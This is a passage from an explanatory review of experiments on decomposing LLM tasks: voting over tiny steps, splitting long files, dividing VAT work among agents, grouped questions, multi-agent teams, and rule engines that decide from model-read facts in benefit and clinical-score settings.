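In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested MAKER, the most extreme use of decomposition and voting so far, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *D* disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. A model that makes one mistake in 100 moves would almost certainly fail within the first thousand.

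MAKER divides the puzzle into the smallest possible steps. Each call gives the model the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. The software repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then passes the new position to the next call. It discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and calls the model again, because the researchers had noticed that replies tend to run long when the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

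The chance that a vote picks the right move follows from a short argument. Suppose that a call gives the right move with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong move *k* ahead. The original has exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. The same holds for every such pair, and the vote therefore picks the right move with probability

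1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

The chance of finishing without an error is this value raised to the power *s*, where *s* is the number of steps. When each call is right 99 per cent of the time, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, and the results for the puzzle with 20 disks are as follows.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
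| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96,059,602 | 0.01 | 99% |

One more vote in the required lead thus turns a probable failure into a near certain success. Meyerson and colleagues also turn the formula round to find the smallest lead that gives a chosen chance of success *t*:

*k* ≥ ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

For *t* = 0.95 this comes to 3.7, so *k* must be 4. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Thirty disks take about a thousand times as many moves as twenty, but *k* rises only from 4 to 6.

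The formulas also show why the steps should be small. A call that returns many moves is right only if every move is right, and two long answers seldom match exactly, so the software has to make many calls before any answer gets ahead. If each move has a 99 per cent chance of being right, giving each call 100 moves roughly doubles the total cost, and giving it 1,000 makes the total more than 10,000 times as high. This reason doesn't apply to a benefit claim, because even a model that decides the whole claim gives one of two answers, so its votes are easy to count.

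In the actual run, the system used the small model GPT-4.1-mini with *k* = 3 and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The lead of three was enough because the model made only about one mistake in 1,000 calls. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success.

Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues tried the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, some mistakes were shared. More steps had two wrong answers in the first two votes than would be expected if errors were independent, especially when the software repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. One step took 18 votes. In sample wrong answers for that step, the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top disk, which was actually listed last, and so chose the same illegal move. The right answer won only because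 the model made this mistake less than half the time.

The Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The prompt contains a complete strategy: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move of another disk. Each step has exactly one right answer, which a short program could compute, so the researchers could measure the model's accuracy in advance and choose *k* accordingly. The steps are also about equally hard. Lind's town has none of these advantages with household size. The scheme may not define the term clearly, and the town can estimate the model's accuracy only by having people read a sample of files.

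Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one, and that some important problems may not be divisible in this way. In an early test of a more general version, the model itself divided up multiplications of large numbers. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 per cent of those with six digits. This is encouraging, but multiplication also has known steps and a single right answer.

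### Long files and three sources of error

So far, the model has read the whole file for each question. When a file is very long, the office can instead split it into pieces, have the model read each one separately and then combine the partial results (*aggregation*). In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace the errors of such a system to three sources.

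The file is split because the model makes more mistakes as its input gets longer. But splitting can cause errors if the parts depend on each other. Lind's tenancy agreement might list her son as an occupant, but a model call given only her covering letter can't use that information. Combining the partial results can also introduce errors, even if each result is correct.

Xu and colleagues illustrate faulty aggregation with a search for the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one piece of the list contains 3, 8 and 9 and another contains 4, 5 and 7. If each call returns the second smallest number in its piece, the results are 8 and 5, which leave out the right answer, 4. Each call has to return its two smallest numbers instead. The same problem can occur with savings. An applicant with 6,200 euros in one bank and 5,000 in another is under the limit of 10,000 on each statement but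 over it in total. If an office asks only whether the savings on each statement are below the limit, both answers will be correct but the award will be wrong. The office should ask for the amounts and have the rule engine add them.

The three sources of loss combine by multiplication. If perfect partial results would allow a score of 95 per cent of the maximum, the actual aggregation keeps 97 per cent of that, and the model's mistakes in reading the pieces leave 90 per cent of the remainder, the system scores 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 83 per cent. This formula is true by definition. Predicting that splitting helps on long inputs requires a further assumption, that the loss in a single call grows faster than the length of the input. Cutting the input into pieces of fixed size makes the loss grow only in proportion to length, so beyond some length splitting gives a lower loss than a single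 call.

The experiments support this for some tasks. Xu and colleagues gave models up to 128,000 tokens, several hundred pages of text. When Llama 3.1 70B had to find one entry in a long list, it was right every time up to 32,000 tokens but only 15 per cent of the time at 128,000. Splitting the text into pieces of 16,000 tokens made it right every time again. When the task was to find, say, the third largest number in a list, splitting the text into pieces of that size raised the same model's accuracy from 9 per cent in a single call to 57 per cent. GPT-4o, then a much stronger model, was right 33 per cent of the time in a single call.

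Splitting did not help when the model had to work out which character's name was missing from a long script. Llama got 18 per cent right in one call, 17 per cent with pieces of 64,000 tokens and 4 per cent with pieces of 1,000. The clues to who is speaking are spread across conversations throughout the script, so a short piece contains too few of them. On open questions about a long text, the result depended on piece size. Llama's answers scored 0.56 for overlap with the reference answer in one call, 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens and 0.44 with pieces of 1,000. Letting neighbouring pieces share 1,000 tokens brought little benefit and lowered the 0.63 score to 0.54.

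All these models date from 2024, and GPT-4o already found the list entry every time at the full length. Newer models may well handle much longer files before splitting helps. Lind's file is only a few pages long, so her town has no reason to split it because of length, though a hospital with a thick patient record might. The best size of piece differed between tasks and models, so an office has to find it by trial, but this needn't take long. When Xu and colleagues tried each size on just five documents, the size they picked matched the best possible score in four of six cases.

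## What do experiments show when only the division of work changes?

Several recent studies compare a single model call or worker with several, keeping most other things the same. In most of them a model still chooses the outcome, so they test the effect of dividing the work, not of handing the decision to people or rules.

### Value added tax with one to five workers

The study that comes closest to a claim of benefit is a pilot on value added tax (VAT). In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had a model work out the tax on 40 invented sales within and between four European countries. The model had to categorize each invoice item, determine which country's tax applied, look up the rate, check for exemptions and decide who owed the tax. The reverse charge complicates the last step. Under this rule, a business that buys from a supplier in another EU country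 accounts for the tax itself. A rule engine supplied the right answer for every step and for the whole case, so Santos could see where each mistake began.

In four arrangements, ordinary software routed each case through one, two, three or five workers. Each worker was the same model, given the instructions, tools and information for its own steps. With two workers, one handled the category and the country and the other did the rest. With three, the category and the country each had a separate worker, and with five, every step had its own. The software checked the form and consistency of each result and sent faulty ones back to be redone. In a fifth arrangement, a single agent (a model that works in a loop and calls tools as it needs them) did the whole case without this software. Every arrangement used Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost model from October 2025, and ran each case five times. The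 study includes 4,400 runs, counting the later tests.

| Arrangement | Cases right | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinating software | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 seconds |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 seconds |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 seconds |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 seconds |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 seconds |

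Some division of the work seems to help and too much seems to hurt, but the results did not meet the standard Santos set before seeing them. A middle arrangement had to beat both one worker and five workers, each by a margin whose 95 per cent interval excluded zero. Two workers beat one by 11 points (interval 1 to 21), but they beat five by only 6 (interval −0.5 to +12.5). After Santos corrected for making four main comparisons, the lead over one worker was no longer statistically significant either. He calls the result inconclusive, which seems right for 40 cases.

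The two workers also used 23 per cent more tokens than the single agent, so they may have done better because they had more text. To test this, Santos gave the single agent longer instructions, worked examples and room for notes. It then used 13,230 tokens per case, and its accuracy rose by one point to 76.5 per cent. That left it 6.5 points behind the two workers, but the interval for the gap again included zero. Santos therefore reports, under a rule he had fixed in advance, that the larger token budget could explain the advantage. However, the extra tokens raised the single agent's accuracy so little that they are probably not the whole explanation.

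The best score in the study came from undivided work. In a test of breakdowns, Santos forced a call to time out so that the software had to restart it. With one worker, accuracy rose to 88.0 per cent, 16 points above its usual level, but the work used nearly three times as many tokens. Santos attributes the gain to the software in effect running the whole case about two more times and keeping a version that passed its checks. He hadn't planned to test this, but the result is some evidence for repeating the whole task instead of dividing it.

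### Where the mistakes began

Santos traced each wrong case to the first step that went wrong. None of them began with the category or the exemption.

| Arrangement | Country | Rate | Who owes the tax | All wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 30 | 0 | 19 | 49 |
| One worker | 23 | 0 | 33 | 56 |
| Two workers | 0 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Three workers | 7 | 10 | 17 | 34 |
| Five workers | 6 | 1 | 39 | 46 |

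The single agent most often went wrong early, by making a mistake about the country. With two workers, mistakes about the country disappeared. With five, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the last step, where a worker had to combine other workers' records. Santos concludes that fine division moves errors from the early steps to the final one. This fits the contrast between the single agent and the five workers, but the one-worker arrangement also made most of its first mistakes at the last step, and the middle arrangements made new mistakes about the rate.

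The best division also varied with the type of sale. One worker got 96 per cent of domestic sales right, more than any other arrangement. For sales between businesses in different countries, three workers got 92 per cent right, one worker 70 per cent and five workers 62 per cent. Each type had only ten cases, so these figures are rough.

Dividing the work can also fail when a worker doesn't receive the information it needs. In the first version of the experiment, the specification left the invoice amounts out of the input to the worker that calculated the tax. That worker could calculate the tax only if an earlier worker happened to repeat the amounts, and the two-worker arrangement consistently failed on cases that needed an amount. A single worker with the whole invoice can't lose the amounts in this way. Santos corrected the fault and ran the main experiment again.

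### One false record

Santos also tested what happens when a step produces a convincing mistake. In each case, he replaced one record with a false one that had the right format and cited a real but inapplicable rule. For one domestic sale, the false record applied the reverse charge, listed the customer as owing the tax and set the seller's VAT at zero.

Accuracy fell from 72.0 to 40.5 per cent with one worker, from 83.0 to 34.5 per cent with two or three, and from 77.0 to 31.0 per cent with five. It ended lowest with five workers but fell slightly further with two or three, by 48.5 points against 46. The single agent fell only to 56.0 per cent, but that comparison is unfair because Santos changed the agent's record after it had finished the case, too late for its later steps to use the false information.

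About nine in ten of the runs with workers still passed the software's checks, though most of these gave a wrong answer. The software replaced the false record in about 78 per cent of cases, but later workers might already have used it, and the replacement could also be wrong. When Santos instead made a call time out or a tool fail briefly, accuracy barely fell in any arrangement. Software can easily detect that a result is missing and request it again.

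### Several questions in one prompt

Another way to study the division of work is to put separate questions together. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and gave it 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them in one prompt. The questions were unrelated, and the model had to answer each one but not combine the answers. Separate runs measured its accuracy on single questions, so lucky guesses during selection can't explain any drop in accuracy when the questions share a prompt.

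Accuracy fell on six of the eight sets of questions. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lost about 7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions when it answered ten at a time. The prompts were not too long, since nearly all the responses stayed well within the models' limits. Li and colleagues blame a reduction in reasoning. For seven open-weight models, whose working they could read, they counted the tokens that each model spent on each question. If *T*(1) is the number of tokens for a question asked alone and *T*(*k*) the number when it shares a prompt with *k* − 1 others, then approximately

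*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) = *k*ᵐ,

with a median *m* of −0.54. A question that gets 1,000 tokens of reasoning by itself would get about 380 in a group of six and 290 in a group of ten.

The models cut long and short reasoning by roughly the same proportion, but accuracy fell most on the questions that needed long reasoning, probably because the models had been reasoning more than necessary on easy questions. To check that shorter reasoning itself lowers accuracy, the researchers asked questions one at a time and stopped the model's reasoning at about the length it had reached when the questions were grouped. Accuracy fell again, and again it fell most on the questions that needed long reasoning. The drop was larger than with grouped questions, probably because stopping the model suddenly is more disruptive than letting it shorten its own reasoning.

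This is good evidence that shorter reasoning contributes to the errors, but it doesn't explain why models shorten their reasoning. Other factors also affect accuracy. Versions of another model, OLMo 3 7B, from three training stages shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the version from the last stage lost much less accuracy than the other two.

On two sets of questions that needed little reasoning, most models did better when the questions shared a prompt. In groups of six, accuracy on one of these sets rose by an average of 2.4 points. For Lind's town, this suggests asking for income, savings and address together and for household size in a separate call. But Li and colleagues tested only unrelated questions, and Lind's five facts come from one file and are relevant to each other. The town would also have to repeat its tests whenever it changed models, because although a given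 model tended to fail on the same questions whatever the group size (a correlation of 0.81), different models failed on largely different questions (0.24).

### Work that can run in parallel

Whether the steps depend on each other matters more in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents work independently and software combines their answers. In the second, a coordinating agent assigns and checks the work. In the third, the agents discuss the task with each other, and the fourth combines discussion with a coordinator. The researchers tested these arrangements on six sets of tasks with up to nine models, and gave teams and single agents the same total budget.

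On questions for a junior financial analyst, the single agent was right 34.9 per cent of the time and the team with a coordinator 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, the best team 34.6 per cent and the worst 17.0 per cent. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the relative change from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3 per cent.

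The financial questions are easy to divide. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a player who wants to build a wall looks up the recipe, puts the stones in the grid and crafts the wall, and each step depends on the one before. The coordinator had one agent look up the recipe, had a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third. Their messages to each other used tokens that a single agent would have used on the task. A team with a larger token budget might have lost less performance, but the experiment didn't test this because it kept the budgets equal.

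Teams also differed in how well they contained mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under a coordinator, but these figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Lind's claim involves both kinds of work. The town can read her income, savings and tenancy in any order, but it can't choose the income limit until it knows the household size. VAT cases also involve both kinds, which may be why dividing the work into two or three parts gave the best results there.

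### When dividing costs more than it saves

Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, offer a theory of when to stop dividing. They study annotation, in which people or models mark up a text, for example by finding every name in it and labelling each as a person, a place or a company. Their formula for the effort of a set of sub-tasks adds four quantities for each one:

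effort = *w*₁ × new entities to find + *w*₂ × possible answers + *w*₃ × text to read + *w*₄ × categories to consider.

The weights depend on who does the work, and dividing the work is worthwhile only if the total for the sub-tasks is no greater than the total for the whole task. The benefit comes from the second quantity. A text of 100 words contains 5,050 possible stretches of consecutive words (100 × 101 / 2), any of which could be a name of any type. If annotators first mark each name's type and rough location, someone else can set its exact boundaries by looking at a few words on either side.

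The work can be divided further by asking a separate yes-or-no question for each pairing of a name with a type. With 20 names and 10 types, that makes 200 questions. Each has only two possible answers, but the annotator has to read a name and a type 200 times, and the extra reading can take more effort than the simpler answers save. Gandhi and Strubell did not test this case. They cite a comparison in which a small model that considered all the labels in one pass was cheaper and more accurate than another small model that needed one pass per label, though the two models also differed in other ways.

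The formula also has no term for ambiguity, as they acknowledge, so it would rate the question about Lind's household size as easy.

Their more useful advice is to find the entities first and give that step to the most capable annotator, because mistakes made there carry into later steps. The town could first list everyone named in Lind's file, then ask where each person lives and what each earns. The later questions are narrower because each concerns one named person, but if the list leaves out Lind's son, nobody will ask about him.

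### Do stronger models need less division?

If a single call is right 96 per cent of the time, dividing the task can improve accuracy by at most four percentage points, and each handover can introduce new mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. On a set of software repairs, where the single agent succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time, every kind of team did slightly worse.

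The 45 per cent figure is not a general limit. On a set of office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9 per cent and a team that discussed the work scored 66.4 per cent. On command-line tasks, adding a coordinator lowered the score even though the single agent scored only 34.4 per cent. After allowing for the similarity of results within each set of tasks, Kim and colleagues could no longer confirm the link between a single agent's score and the benefit of more agents. Dividing the work also appeared to help on Santos's VAT cases, although the single agent was already right on three quarters of them.

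Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared older and newer models on the same science questions, this time including questions the models sometimes got wrong.

| Model | Released | Right, asked singly | Right, in groups of six | Tokens per question, singly | Tokens per question, in sixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 7B | 2025 | 49.1% | 23.6% | 6,686 | 1,305 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 58.7% | 53.4% | 5,973 | 1,950 |
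| Qwen3 14B | 2025 | 61.5% | 51.8% | 4,597 | 1,500 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2026 | 83.2% | 79.2% | 4,303 | 2,740 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 89.5% | 88.7% | 689 | 564 |

The two models from 2026 lost the least accuracy and cut their output the least. Capability alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3 14B did better than Qwen3 8B on single questions but lost more in groups. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the comparison, lost less than one point in groups of six but about 7 points in groups of ten on questions it had reliably solved alone. For that model, separate calls were worthwhile with ten questions but nearly unnecessary with six.

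The experiments with several workers used older models. Santos used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was about ten months old when he published his study. He expects that a stronger model might get nearly every case right, which would shrink the differences. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. They also tested frontier models they had not used to fit their formula, and report that the same kinds of team tended to suit the same tasks. So the gain from dividing the work may shrink with better models while the effect of the task's structure remains.

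An office that changes its model can find out which arrangement works better for its own work by running both on files that staff have already checked. Santos estimates that it would take about 90 cases to confirm a difference of the size he saw.

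## Do rules decide better than the model, once the model has read the case?

In tests so far, rule engines have decided better than models when a case involves dozens of rules, or when the answer is a complete list drawn from many documents. A rule engine can also work out whether a missing fact matters more reliably than a model can. On short files with few rules, a strong model that decides alone is about as accurate as a rule engine and often cheaper. A rule engine with a badly chosen rule can do worse than the model it replaces.

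### How a reading becomes a fact

A rule engine needs to separate facts from claims a model has only reported. Handschuh and colleagues build the exchange from four moves: request, receipt, accept and ask. Lind's payslip would go through them as follows.

1. A rule covers every unread document, so it produces a request for the payslip. A program beside the engine sends the text to the model and asks for each fact in a fixed format.
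2. The model returns the value "1,850" with a supporting quotation. The program stores this reply as a receipt, checks the quotation against the payslip and records whether the value occurs in the quoted words.
3. Another rule accepts the value if the quotation is genuine and a payslip is the kind of document that can prove income. Otherwise it refuses the value and records why. A fact that the model doesn't report stays unknown.
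4. The rules of the scheme use the accepted facts to derive the outcome. If they need a fact that is unknown, a rule produces a question for a person, and the answer comes back as another receipt.

The kind of document matters because a genuine quotation doesn't always prove the claim it contains. If Lind's covering letter says that she has 6,200 euros in savings, the model can quote it, but the town may want to accept only a bank statement.

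Checking that the value occurs in the quotation works well for income but fails for household size, because the number 2 doesn't appear in Lind's sentence about her son. The town would have to drop that check for household size, the field that most needs one. Handschuh and colleagues recommend a second reader, a person or a cross-check against another source for such values.

They also set five conditions, which they call invariants, for any system of this kind. The engine treats whatever the model writes as data and never runs it as a rule without a check. The software stores every answer with its date, model and inputs so that the office can replay a decision. Rules determine which statements count and what happens next. The rules accept a statement only on evidence they can check, never because the model reports high confidence. Finally, the software distinguishes failed calls from unknown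 facts. If the server breaks down while the model is reading Lind's bank statement, the office tries again instead of asking her for a statement she has already sent.

These conditions are easy to break without noticing. Handschuh and colleagues examined the code of one system, built for a programming competition, that recorded "yes" whenever it could not reach the model. The rules then worked correctly from an answer the model had never given. Handschuh and colleagues also warn of checks that have no effect, such as when software records that a quotation is missing but no rule uses the result.

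### Copying what needs no judgement

Some fields don't need a model. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns the log of an industrial shift into a summary for the next crew. In the first version, one prompt produced the whole summary in JSON, a structured text format. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section.

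The engineers listed every field of the summary and checked which values were already in the log. More than half were, including times and severity levels. They rebuilt the system to run in four passes. First, software copies those fields from the log. The model then sorts and classifies the records. Next, software merges the two results, keeping the original value where they differ. Finally, the model links each conclusion to the records that support it.

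On 15 invented logs, the share of summaries with every required section rose from 0 to 47 per cent. The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, which left sections empty. The engineers then made the software write in those sections what it had checked and that it had found nothing. This raised the share to 73 and then 100 per cent.

These figures measure whether the sections were present but not whether they were correct, and the model still did all the classifying. The case therefore supports having software copy known values, but it offers little evidence on whether rules decide better. For Lind's town, it suggests that if she types her savings into an online form, software should copy the number.

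An entry of "nothing found" also needs careful reading, because an operator who logged nothing may have had a quiet shift or been too busy to write.

### Unknown facts that matter

The same problem is more dangerous in medicine, where a note that doesn't mention coughing up blood doesn't rule it out. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested what happens when software distinguishes findings that a note doesn't mention from those it rules out. The tests used clinical risk scores, in which a patient's total points determine their category.

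The HEART score for chest pain is one example. It gives points for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk, and 7 or more high risk. Treatment usually depends on the risk category rather than the exact score.

In Vera Zúñiga's design, a model reads the note and marks each input as present, explicitly absent or unknown, with a quotation. Ordinary code changes a mark to unknown if its quotation isn't in the note, then calculates every score that is still possible.

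Suppose the note documents two points and the troponin result is missing. Troponin adds 0, 1 or 2 points, so the total could be 2, 3 or 4. The patient could be at low or moderate risk, so the code prompts for the result. If the note documents zero points, the total can only be 0, 1 or 2. The risk is low whatever the test shows, so the code doesn't prompt for the result.

With several unknowns, the definition has to consider them together. Let *c* be the category, *K* the known facts and *z* one way of filling in all the other unknowns. An unknown input is decision-relevant if it has two possible values, *a* and *b*, such that for at least one *z*

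*c*(*K*, *a*, *z*) ≠ *c*(*K*, *b*, *z*).

Suppose a patient has one known point, and the troponin and heart tracing, both unknown, can each add zero to two more. The total lies between 1 and 5, and either result could raise it from 3 to 4, depending on the other. The code requests one of them and recalculates. If troponin adds nothing, the total can't exceed 3, and the code no longer needs the heart tracing.

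The method would work for housing benefit too. If Lind and her neighbour both left the savings box blank, the town would have to ask Lind about her savings, but not her neighbour, because his income already disqualifies him.

### 1,200 invented patients

Vera Zúñiga created 200 patients for each of six scores, which cover chest pain, pneumonia, suspected sepsis, blood clots in the lung (two scores) and kidney function. Each input had a 30 per cent chance of being left out of the patient's note. He then selected cases so that the note gave enough information to determine the category for exactly half the patients. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, which contained traps such as negations, unusual units and values from an earlier visit.

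In three systems, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, read the notes and code made the decisions. The first system asked about every missing input, and the second asked only about inputs that could change the category. The third treated missing inputs as normal, as does MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for medical calculations. In a fourth system, Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, handled the whole case. It read the note and could question the clinician, run the calculator or answer whenever it chose.

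A program played the clinician. In the ideal condition, it answered truthfully, though the troponin result was not yet available for one patient in ten. In the noisy condition, it also could not answer 10 per cent of questions, answered 5 per cent wrongly and often gave a range instead of a number.

| | Ask about everything missing | Ask only what matters | Treat missing as normal | End-to-end agent |
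|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal clinician** | | | | |
| Right category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Questions per patient | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Questions that could not change the category | 48.1% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Answered before the category was settled | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0.2% |
| Category too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| **Noisy clinician** | | | | |
| Right category | 87.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
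| Answered before the category was settled | 0% | 0% | 38.7% | 2.7% |
| Category too low | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 0.5% |

With an ideal clinician, the agent was as accurate as the best code. The large difference was between two systems that both decided by code. The one that treated missing findings as normal put 8.5 per cent of patients in too low a category (95 per cent interval 7.1 to 10.2). Taking the decision away from the model therefore didn't make it safe, and the rule for missing findings mattered far more than whether a model or code applied the rules.

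With a noisy clinician, the code that asked only the questions that mattered was more accurate than the agent, at 87.0 per cent against 83.5. Most of the lost accuracy came from cases where the clinician couldn't answer the one decisive question, so the code gave no category, which counted as wrong. When the code did give a category, it was right about 97 per cent of the time.

In the same condition, the system that treated missing information as normal had the highest accuracy in the table, because it seldom asked questions and so seldom got "I don't know" as an answer. Yet it still placed 8.4 per cent of patients in too low a category, and choosing by accuracy alone would have meant picking the most dangerous system. The safer systems rate roughly one patient in ten too high when the clinician is noisy, if they put every unsettled patient in the highest category still possible.

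### Which reader, and how complete a note?

The end-to-end agent was more accurate than the code when the notes were messy. Vera Zúñiga had 559 of the notes rewritten with fragments, abbreviations and typing errors. The agent was right for 99.8 per cent of these patients, and the code with Haiku as its reader for 98.6 per cent (p = 0.047). The code had not changed, so the drop in accuracy came from Haiku's reading. When Qwen3.5-9B, a model that runs on a laptop, read the same notes, the code was right for 99.5 per cent. Nobody tested the code with Opus 5.5 as the reader, so the agent's advantage may come from stronger reading rather than from letting one model do everything.

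The two small readers also made different mistakes on clean notes. Qwen marked as unknown 17 per cent of the findings that the notes explicitly ruled out. The code then asked about them, which raised the number of questions to 1.23 per patient and left accuracy at 99.8 per cent. About once in 45 patients, Haiku marked a finding as absent when the note didn't mention it, which explains most of its few errors. A reader should therefore mark a finding as unknown when it is unsure, because that adds a question, while a false "absent" can lead to a wrong decision.

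In another version, the system also asked the clinician to confirm important readings when Haiku's confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 99.4 to 99.7 per cent, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A stricter setting caught 19 errors instead of 9, but nearly doubled the number of questions.

Real documents often leave out findings that the rules need. In 584 published case reports, Haiku and the code found enough information to settle the category in only 52 per cent. The share was 90 per cent for PERC, a test that can rule out a clot in the lung, and 13 per cent for HEART. PERC rules out a clot only if the patient meets every criterion, so one failed criterion settles the result. HEART adds points from many inputs and usually needs more of them. Treating missing findings as normal gave the right category for 69 per cent of all reports and 22 per cent of those for HEART.

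That convention does more harm when more inputs are missing. In further simulations with perfect reading, its accuracy was 96.4 per cent when a tenth of the inputs were missing and 82.4 per cent when half were. The patients and clinicians in the main experiment were invented, a single physician reviewed all the scoring rules, and Haiku read notes written by a model from its own family. A small comparison suggested that using notes from the same family added about 3 percentage points to accuracy. The differences in safety between the systems are probably more reliable than the accuracy figures.

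### Few rules and many rules

The clinical scores have between 3 and 11 inputs each. To test longer sets of rules, Handschuh and colleagues invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. In one arrangement, a model had all the rules in its prompt and applied them during the conversation. In the other, rules determined each question, a model phrased it, and a separate model call judged whether the answer met one criterion.

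The second arrangement decided all 770 conversations correctly. The model alone got at least 58 of 60 right with up to 48 questions, but only 39 with 64 questions and 31 with 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe. The second arrangement therefore became substantially more accurate than the model alone at around 64 rules in a single conversation.

Weaker models gained more from the rules. With its reasoning switched off, the same model decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly without the rules and all 30 with them. Among six models small enough to run locally, one with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was good enough to work with the rules on single decisions. Without the rules, none of the models with up to 70 billion parameters reached the required standard.

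Handschuh and colleagues built FrameX, the rule engine they tested, and their invented interview with exact rules suits such an engine well. They fixed the designs and criteria before the runs, which makes selective reporting less likely. But most of the measurements use one family of models, and a stronger model might move the break-even point well beyond 64. Lind's scheme has four conditions, so on this evidence her town would have no reason to prefer a rule engine for accuracy.

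Rules might do better than the model if officials asked a question about every claimant at once, such as which households would lose the benefit if the income limits fell by 50 euros. In a collection of 100 agreements spread over 376 documents, a model alone answered questions about single decisions correctly. It failed all six questions that required an exact and complete list, but it was running at a low reasoning setting. When the model first extracted the facts, and rules then compiled the lists from them, all ten answers were right. Extraction cost 43.6 cents once, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so extraction would pay for itself after about 37 questions if the rules cost nothing to run.

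### Where the model alone did as well

Handschuh and colleagues report four situations in which rules brought no advantage, including the shorter interviews and a clean review of five documents. In the document review, a strong model without rules decided correctly in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the version with rules, and took a third of the time.

Cost was no reason to use rules in the long interviews either. Suppliers charge less for repeated input, such as a long prompt sent to the model at every turn. With that discount, the two arrangements cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions.

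In the fourth situation, the quotation check itself lowered accuracy. A small open model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60 per cent of values correctly by itself, but only 45 per cent when a rule required an exact quotation for each. The model could not quote well enough to support some of its correct values, so the rule rejected them. An office that uses a small model would have to loosen the check or send the rejected values to a person.

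A test with simulated telephone callers at first looked like a fifth such case. The model alone chose the right level of urgency in 274 of 280 runs, and the version with rules in only 243. The stored verdicts showed that all its errors came from one fault in how the second model judged answers. After a single correction, the version with rules was right in 278 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. This put it level with the model alone, so the rules didn't improve accuracy in the end, but the stored verdicts made the fault easy to find.

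Rules can also help by dividing up the model's work while leaving the choice to the model. In a test with 77 kinds of customer request, rules required a small model to choose a group first and then a label within it. Accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than with a single prompt that listed every label. When the researchers put the groups into that single prompt instead, accuracy fell sharply.

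### Letting the stricter answer win

An office can also have both the rules and the model decide, and take the more cautious answer. For payments, the answers might be release, hold and block, from least to most cautious. If the rules would release a payment but the model would hold it because the message looks fraudulent, the office holds it. If the model gives no answer, that counts as a hold.

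One team in the programming competition tested this with a small model and 500 invented invoices, of which 300 should not have been paid. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, and the coded checks alone paid 89. Together they paid none, but they held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. On a separate set, an earlier version paid 29 of 600 invoices that it should have stopped. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and did not repeat the test.

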